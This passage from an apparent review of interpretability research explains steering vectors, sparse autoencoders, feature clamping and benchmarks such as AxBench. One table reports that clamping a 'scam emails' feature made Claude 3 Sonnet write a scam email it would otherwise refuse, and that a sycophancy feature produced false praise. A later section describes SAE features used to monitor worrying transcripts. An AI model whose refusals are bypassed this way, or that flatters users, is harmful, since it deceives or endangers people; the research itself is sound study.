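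Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict steering success and can be calculated from only the activations used to compute the vector. The first, *directional agreement*, is the cosine similarity between the vector and the activation difference for each pair of answers. Suppose the differences for two pairs are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but each difference has a similarity of only 0.20 with it, so the average describes neither pair well.

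*Separability* measures how far apart the two groups of activations are along the vector, relative to their spread. The groups formed two tight, separate clusters in datasets that were easy to steer, and overlapped heavily in difficult ones. When either measurement was higher, steering had larger effects and moved fewer samples the wrong way.

Collecting more examples won't help with a behaviour that has low agreement. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors computed from different random samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the average was already precise. But a precise average can still summarise the examples poorly.

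*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The measurements fit this explanation, but poor labels or a dataset that mixed several behaviours under one name could also explain them, and Tan and colleagues consider both possible. Some pairs of vectors computed from different types of prompt had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well, which fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that very different vectors can have the same effect.

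Both measurements also describe a dataset as a whole, so a researcher can use them to predict that a behaviour will be hard to steer, but not which inputs steering will push in the wrong direction.

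## Sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet: learning features and clamping them

To find a direction from a difference of averages, researchers must first choose a single trait and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which implies that each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

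### From an activation to features and back

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the feature directions d_i and a constant:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

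Training adjusts the weights of both layers to minimise

loss = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

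For example, suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same three directions with b_i = −0.2, let b_dec be zero, and let λ = 0.4. The SAE processes the activation (2, 0) as follows:

1. The dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1.
2. Adding the bias gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU turns these into 1.8, 0 and 0.
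3. The decoder returns 1.8d₁ = (1.8, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.76.

The penalty is necessary because three directions in a plane can produce the same activation in many ways. For instance, 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ both equal (2, 0), but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second.

The encoder does worse when two features are on together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Each direction points partly against the other, so both dot products are only 0.5 and the encoder outputs strengths of 0.3. A more elaborate algorithm could solve for the correct strengths. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues chose the simple encoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model can't access. An SAE's encoder is similar to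 the MLP layers inside the model, so it should be about as good at separating features.

### Shrinkage, sparsity and splitting

In the example, the SAE assigned a strength of 1.8 instead of 2, and further training would not fix this. If one feature is active with true strength a and the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the strength that minimizes the loss is always 0.2 too low, a bias known as shrinkage.

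Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. With k = 1 and no encoder bias, it would rebuild (2, 0) exactly. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try different values of λ and see how many features each one leaves active.

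A disadvantage of a fixed k is that a comma gets as many active features as a more meaningful word. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average number of active features, so the number can vary from token to token. With an average of 32 active features, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, use a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a strength of 2 stays at 2 and a strength of 0.3 becomes 0. The loss, as *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) sets it out, is

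‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty for an active feature is λ whether its strength is 1 or 10, so shrinking the feature doesn't lower the penalty as long as it stays active. But the number of active features changes in jumps, and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so ordinary training can't use the derivative to reduce it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore substitute an approximate derivative.

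None of these changes addresses feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. It found one "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million.

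Splitting can leave gaps in the general feature. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes the first-letter information, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by leaving the L feature off whenever the word is "lion". Ablating the L feature then won't remove the first-letter information from "lion".

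Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent this. Each one contains several dictionaries trained together. Each dictionary includes all the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest dictionary has an L feature but no "lion" feature, the L feature has to be active on "lion" to keep the error low. General features can therefore survive as the dictionary grows.

### Two tests from 2023

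Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations from its 512 MLP neurons. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active.

Setting the Arabic-script feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held the feature at its highest observed strength, the model continued a list of 1 to 10 with Arabic script. Because the SAE's training never used the model's output, these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so the feature may be cleaner than most.

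Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested whether a few features could account for a particular answer. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the feature strengths, f̄_j. They then edited the activations for the original sentence:

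x′ = x + Σ (f̄_j − f_j)d_j

where the sum covers only a chosen set of features. Changing relatively few of them moved the model's predictions close to those for the Vanessa sentence. Reaching the same closeness with principal components, the directions of greatest variance, took more directions and larger edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues measured closeness by KL divergence and did not report how often the top answer became "Vanessa". The experiment shows that a small set of features carries much of the information about the name, but not that anyone could have identified those features from their labels, because the researchers ranked them by their measured effect on 50 of these sentences.

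### Labelling and checking 34 million features

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues used the L1 penalty to train three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

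Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues later reduced the proportion of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to model the remaining reconstruction error.

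No one can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would be active on other fragments. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. For the first five features of one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 for the description "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for the description of a feature that responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names.

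Templeton and colleagues used Claude in the same way and also tested specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 examples for each of four features with simple interpretations, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weak ones were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. In a separate comparison, 100 randomly chosen features were significantly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

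Sensitivity (whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present) was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average strength in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

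The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely to have its own feature if it was common in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of around a billion working features. They think finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

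A concept can be represented without a feature of its own, because several features can specify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. The researchers also admit that they have no direct measure of success. Training minimises a combination of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but they don't know how well this tracks their goal of an accurate and understandable account of the model.

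### Clamping a feature

Clamping holds a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out so much of the activation that the simplest method, replacing the activation with a reconstruction in which one feature's strength is changed, would damage the model even if no strength were changed. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. This SAE still scored 98.2% on a common measure of reconstruction quality, because the measure uses a very weak baseline, the model's loss when the whole activation is set to zero.

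Templeton and colleagues avoid the damage by keeping the reconstruction error. They write the activation as

x = x̂ + error

then change one feature in x̂ and add the same error back. If c is the new strength and d_i has length 1, everything else cancels and the edit is

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x))d_i

In the example with three features, the SAE rebuilds (2, 0) as (1.8, 0), with an error of (0.2, 0). Clamping feature 2 at a strength of 1 changes the reconstruction to (1.3, 0.87), and adding the error back gives (1.5, 0.87). This is the same kind of edit as setting a concept's value along a single direction, except that the encoder measures the current strength.

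The researchers clamped features at every token position, including those in the prompt. They give each strength as a multiple of the highest strength they observed for that feature in the SAE's training data. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. The table lists some of their other results.

| Feature | Strength | What the model did |
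|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5× | Gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
| Addition | 5× | Answered that code multiplying 1 by 2 prints 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Praised a user for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write |
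| Internal conflict | 2× | Revealed a word it would otherwise have claimed to forget |

Templeton and colleagues interpreted the features from texts that activated them, then clamped them on prompts where they were inactive. The effects matched the interpretations, so the interpretations had some predictive value. The code results are especially convincing because just making words about errors or addition more likely would not easily produce a consistent wrong calculation.

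However, these are individual successes, and the paper doesn't report how often clamping worked or what random features did at the same strengths. All the strengths in the table are outside the range the researchers had observed. They found that interesting effects usually required such strengths, perhaps because several related features are normally active together and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

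Scaling Monosemanticity also tried steering with a difference of average activations in seven cases where clamping had worked. This worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in the other five, but the averages came from only a few examples, so the comparison is weak.

### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

Setting a feature to zero is a gentler test, since most features are off on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues used it to look for intermediate steps in how the model completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model needs to get from Bryant to Los Angeles or his team, the Lakers, and then to California.

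They measured the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. To estimate what each feature contributed to this difference, they calculated its attribution:

attribution_i = f_i(x)(g·d_i)

where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. If a feature has strength 4 and g·d_i is 0.5, setting the feature to zero should lower the difference by about 2. This is only a linear estimate, so they also set every active feature to zero, one feature and one token position at a time, and ran the remaining layers.

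The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations, because the California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt and the Los Angeles feature the 162nd. Across this example and one about emotions, the effect of removing a feature had a correlation of only 0.12 with how strongly it activated, but about 0.81 with its attribution.

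As a check, the researchers changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. The mention of Bryant alone therefore doesn't explain their effect on the original question.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, the method sometimes found features related to trivia questions or places in general, and for some prompts it found no interesting intermediate steps. The test shows only that removing "California" makes "Sacramento" less likely relative to "Albany". A stronger test would replace California with another state and check whether the model names that state's capital. Later researchers did this kind of test with the Jacobian lens, swapping "spider" for "ant".

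### Steering and social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) measured the effects of steering systematically instead of relying on individual examples. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. They measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

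They tried steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The study doesn't define the units of the steering factor. If they are multiples of the feature's maximum, as in the earlier paper, then the Golden Gate Bridge and scam email demonstrations used strengths that impair the model's general knowledge.

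Within the useful range, steering often changed the intended behaviour, but it also changed other behaviours. The table shows the effect of raising the factor from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
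| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | – |

The anti-abortion feature therefore affected answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. One likely reason is that the model has learned that people who oppose abortion more often oppose immigration too, at least in American politics. If so, the feature may represent a political outlook broader than opposition to abortion. A learned association of this kind explains less well why a feature about gender would affect age bias. That feature may have made the model more likely to choose stereotyped answers in general. Steering with unrelated features would have shown how much these scores change after any edit of the same size.

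The gender result also shows that you can't infer the direction of a feature's effect from its label. The feature is active on text that discusses gender bias, but amplifying it made the model's answer more biased. Without steering, the model offered both "he" and "she" when asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at 5 times its maximum, the model replied that the sentence usually continues with a feminine pronoun. The researchers note that they identified features by the texts that activate them, which doesn't guarantee that a feature's effect on the output will match.

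The most promising results came from two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple Perspectives", which tended to reduce bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising "Multiple Perspectives" from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

The researchers list several limitations:

- The tests were multiple-choice, so they may not reflect how the model behaves in conversation.
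- The 29 features were a tiny fraction of the millions available.
- Each score came from ten sampled answers per question, which made small effects hard to detect.
- Steering affected how the model processed the question as well as how it answered.

In a small preliminary comparison, instructions in the prompt had about as much effect on and off target as steering did.

### Training with a different random seed

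If an SAE's features were the model's own basic units, training again from different random starting weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

They paired every feature in the first SAE with one in the second to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For two SAEs with about 33,000 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

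Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared features tended to have better descriptions, but many unshared ones were also easy to interpret, so a single SAE misses interpretable features that another run would find.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features, so replacing the L1 penalty with TopK to remove shrinkage may make the dictionary less stable. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Templeton and colleagues used the more stable L1 method, but their dictionaries were up to 250 times as large as the one on Llama, so it's hard to say how many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features would reappear with a new seed.

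Earlier evidence had looked more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different seed and found an Arabic-script feature whose activation strengths had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the corresponding feature in the first model. The two results are compatible, because a close match for one distinctive feature is little evidence that the thousands of others also match.

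Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. This doesn't undermine the clamping experiments, which test whether an edit along a direction changes the output, however the direction was found. It matters more for negative findings, because an SAE with no feature for deception, for example, might have had one if it had been trained with a different seed.

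### SAEs in 2026

Researchers still train SAEs in much the same way, though they now often avoid the L1 penalty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK to prevent shrinkage. Anthropic has also developed crosscoders, which it uses to look for features that are consistent across several layers or models, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model responds to a prompt.

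Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes how the interpretability team uses SAEs in safety work. The researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features that were active in it, such as ones representing distress or the possibility that the situation is a test. They can then use these features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or include them in attribution graphs. The team uses SAEs here mainly to suggest and track explanations, whereas the 2024 studies used them mainly for steering.

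SAE features are still hard to use in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features represent syntax or particular words unrelated to safety. One proposed solution is to average the residual stream over a whole turn, much as persona vectors average over an answer, and train the SAE on these averages. The number of active features then no longer grows with the length of the turn.

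The team tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's most active feature represented incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Averaging loses detail, however. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick which of ten turns a set of features came from, it was right 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the averaged one. But when asked which set of features described the turn more completely, it chose the averaged set 77% of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the update doesn't report whether clamping the averaged features changes what the model writes.

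## AxBench: do sparse autoencoders steer better than simpler methods?

Templeton and colleagues compared clamped SAE features with differences of averages in only seven cases, and clamping had already worked in all of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hundreds of concepts and added prompting and fine-tuning. SAEs performed worse than the difference of averages and much worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Several groups have since argued that the test used the wrong features.

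### How AxBench scores a method

The benchmark uses two layers from each of two instruction-tuned Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with labels written by a language model.

Most of the rival methods learn from examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that incorporate it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The steering test then works as follows:

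1. Gemma answers ten general instructions while the method steers it towards the concept, at 14 different strengths.
2. Another language model judges each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f).
3. The harmonic mean combines the three: score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).
4. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for the concept, and the other five provide the reported score.

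Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero rating makes the score zero. An unsteered answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores zero, as does one that repeats the concept's name until the text stops making sense. The steering strength has to fall between these extremes, and for every method tested, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

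### The results

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
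| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The prompting method has a language model write an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights, while LoReFT trains an edit to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single vector that detects the concept and makes responses containing it more likely.

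The difference of averages beat the SAE at all four layers. It won 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons overall, counting ties as half, but only 52% at layer 31 of the larger model. Both methods scored very low on a scale that goes up to 2, so the difference between them matters much less than the gap between them and prompting.

ReFT-r1 also steers by adding one vector, so the SAE's low score doesn't mean a single direction is too weak to steer with. But ReFT-r1 trains its vector on the output, as REMEDI does, so its success is weaker evidence about which directions the model normally uses.

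AxBench also measures how well each method detects concepts in text, and good detection is evidently not enough for good steering. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.940, close to the best, yet it steered worse than the SAE. Wu and colleagues then used the labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the SAE feature that detected it best. This raised the SAE's detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

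The SAE's score also depends on how its features are labeled. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "baseball" but amplifying it produces text about statistics, the SAE scores zero for baseball. The difference of averages avoids this problem because it starts from new examples about baseball. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas, explain at least part of the SAE's poor performance. However, the concepts all come from the SAE's own list, which should give it an advantage.

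### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many features are the wrong kind for steering. *Input features* mainly detect something in the text, while *output features* mainly make certain words more likely. For example, one feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as though it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for "hair" made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

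To find output features, Arad and colleagues compute an *output score*:

1. Apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and keep the 20 tokens it ranks highest.
2. Amplify the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's prediction. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, compute (1 − r/V)p.
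4. Subtract the same quantity for the unedited model.

This requires no examples of the concept. In a sample of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. Removing the features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, made steering more successful on average, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

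Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B. The scores for the other methods are the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

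The filtered SAE gets close to LoRA at layer 20 and beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the test, before any filtering. The repeated test used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and probably different instructions. If those changes nearly tripled the SAE's score, they might have raised the other methods' scores too, so its advantage over ReFT-r1 is uncertain. The filter's effect is clearer at layer 20, where it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

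The filtered average covers only concepts whose features pass the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature fails still has no good feature to use. The output score is therefore most useful for identifying features to avoid.

### Choosing features with labelled data

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tried replacing the automatic labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the features whose predictions best matched each tag.

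They measured how well a feature matched a tag using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature's predictions of the tag are correct) and recall (how often the feature predicts the tag when the tag is present). They adjusted the score as though every tag applied to one post in a thousand, which makes rare and common tags comparable and heavily penalises false alarms. They dropped tags with too few examples and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

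On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for tuning. When they tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement more likely came from the choice of features and labels than from how they applied the edit. The low scores also suggest that the change of judge may have raised Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores.

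But "on par with LoRA" compares scores on two different sets of concepts. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on their tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also kept only the tags that best matched a feature, so their method finds concepts that the SAE can steer towards, whereas AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a given concept.

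Dropping the output score from their method made only a modest difference. This is surprising because AxBench also chose features by how well they detected a concept, and that didn't improve steering. The two procedures differ in several ways, including the data, the penalty for false alarms and whether they can discard concepts with no good match. The experiments don't show which difference matters.

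### What labels leave of the SAE's advantage

SAEs were attractive mainly because they find directions without labelled data, but this saves little when someone can already name the concept. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so a full set of 144 costs under a cent. That set is enough to train ReFT-r1, which outperformed the original SAE features by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues add that a dictionary built from labelled concepts can gain new entries without retraining.

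*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical association with a behaviour does not give the best steering. It also found that features pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, and proposes including these neighbours. This makes the overlap with supervised methods more obvious, because training the probe requires labelled data, which a researcher could use to compute a steering vector directly.

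SAEs still have an advantage over ReFT-r1 as evidence. When a feature matched to a tag also makes the model write about that topic, the effect is less likely to be an artefact of optimisation. Similarly, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is of limited use in a product but useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

SAEs may also help where a concept is hard to isolate with examples. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered reasoning strategies such as backtracking and checking an answer. They first kept only the features that raised the logits of words typical of a strategy, which eliminated over 99% of the SAE's features. They then ranked the remaining features by how well they controlled the model. Their method was over 15% more effective than existing ones, and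 redirecting the model's reasoning raised its accuracy by 7 percentage points. Both stages choose features by their effects, in line with Arad and colleagues' argument.

### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

People usually choose an SAE because its features are easy to understand, and hope those features will also be useful for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. It measured interpretability with automatic descriptions, much as Cunningham and colleagues had, and steering with the AxBench score.

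Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs picked at random from the 90 also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520 active features, it was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero. Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance only weakly, and may not predict it at all for dense SAEs.

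Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the average log-probability of the model's top few predictions changes, whichever tokens those are.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

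The new measure did best on all three models. However, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates its scores.

They also report that the link with interpretability vanishes after selection. But the correlation of −0.07 is between interpretability and the *percentage improvement* from selecting features, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected features steer.

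### SAEs with random parts

A more basic problem with interpretability scores is that an SAE might score well without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

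They then trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. The first version fixed the decoder's directions, and the second fixed the encoder's weights. The third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing (BatchTopK) |
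|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test takes a fact such as "Paris is in France" and copies selected feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

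The soft-frozen SAE matches the trained one on editing and nearly matches it on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). But its directions are only partly random. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting value and 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training picks out, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is very high. The result may show only that moderately accurate directions are good enough for these tests.

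The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner control, and it does clearly worse. The gap is also larger than the raw scores suggest, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by failing on the target but preserving every other fact. Measured from that baseline, random directions gain roughly a third to a half as much as trained ones.

On detection, however, the frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE. Both reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity level when a probe could use only the best feature for each concept. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and propose these baselines as a minimum check for new designs.

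### Google DeepMind's negative results

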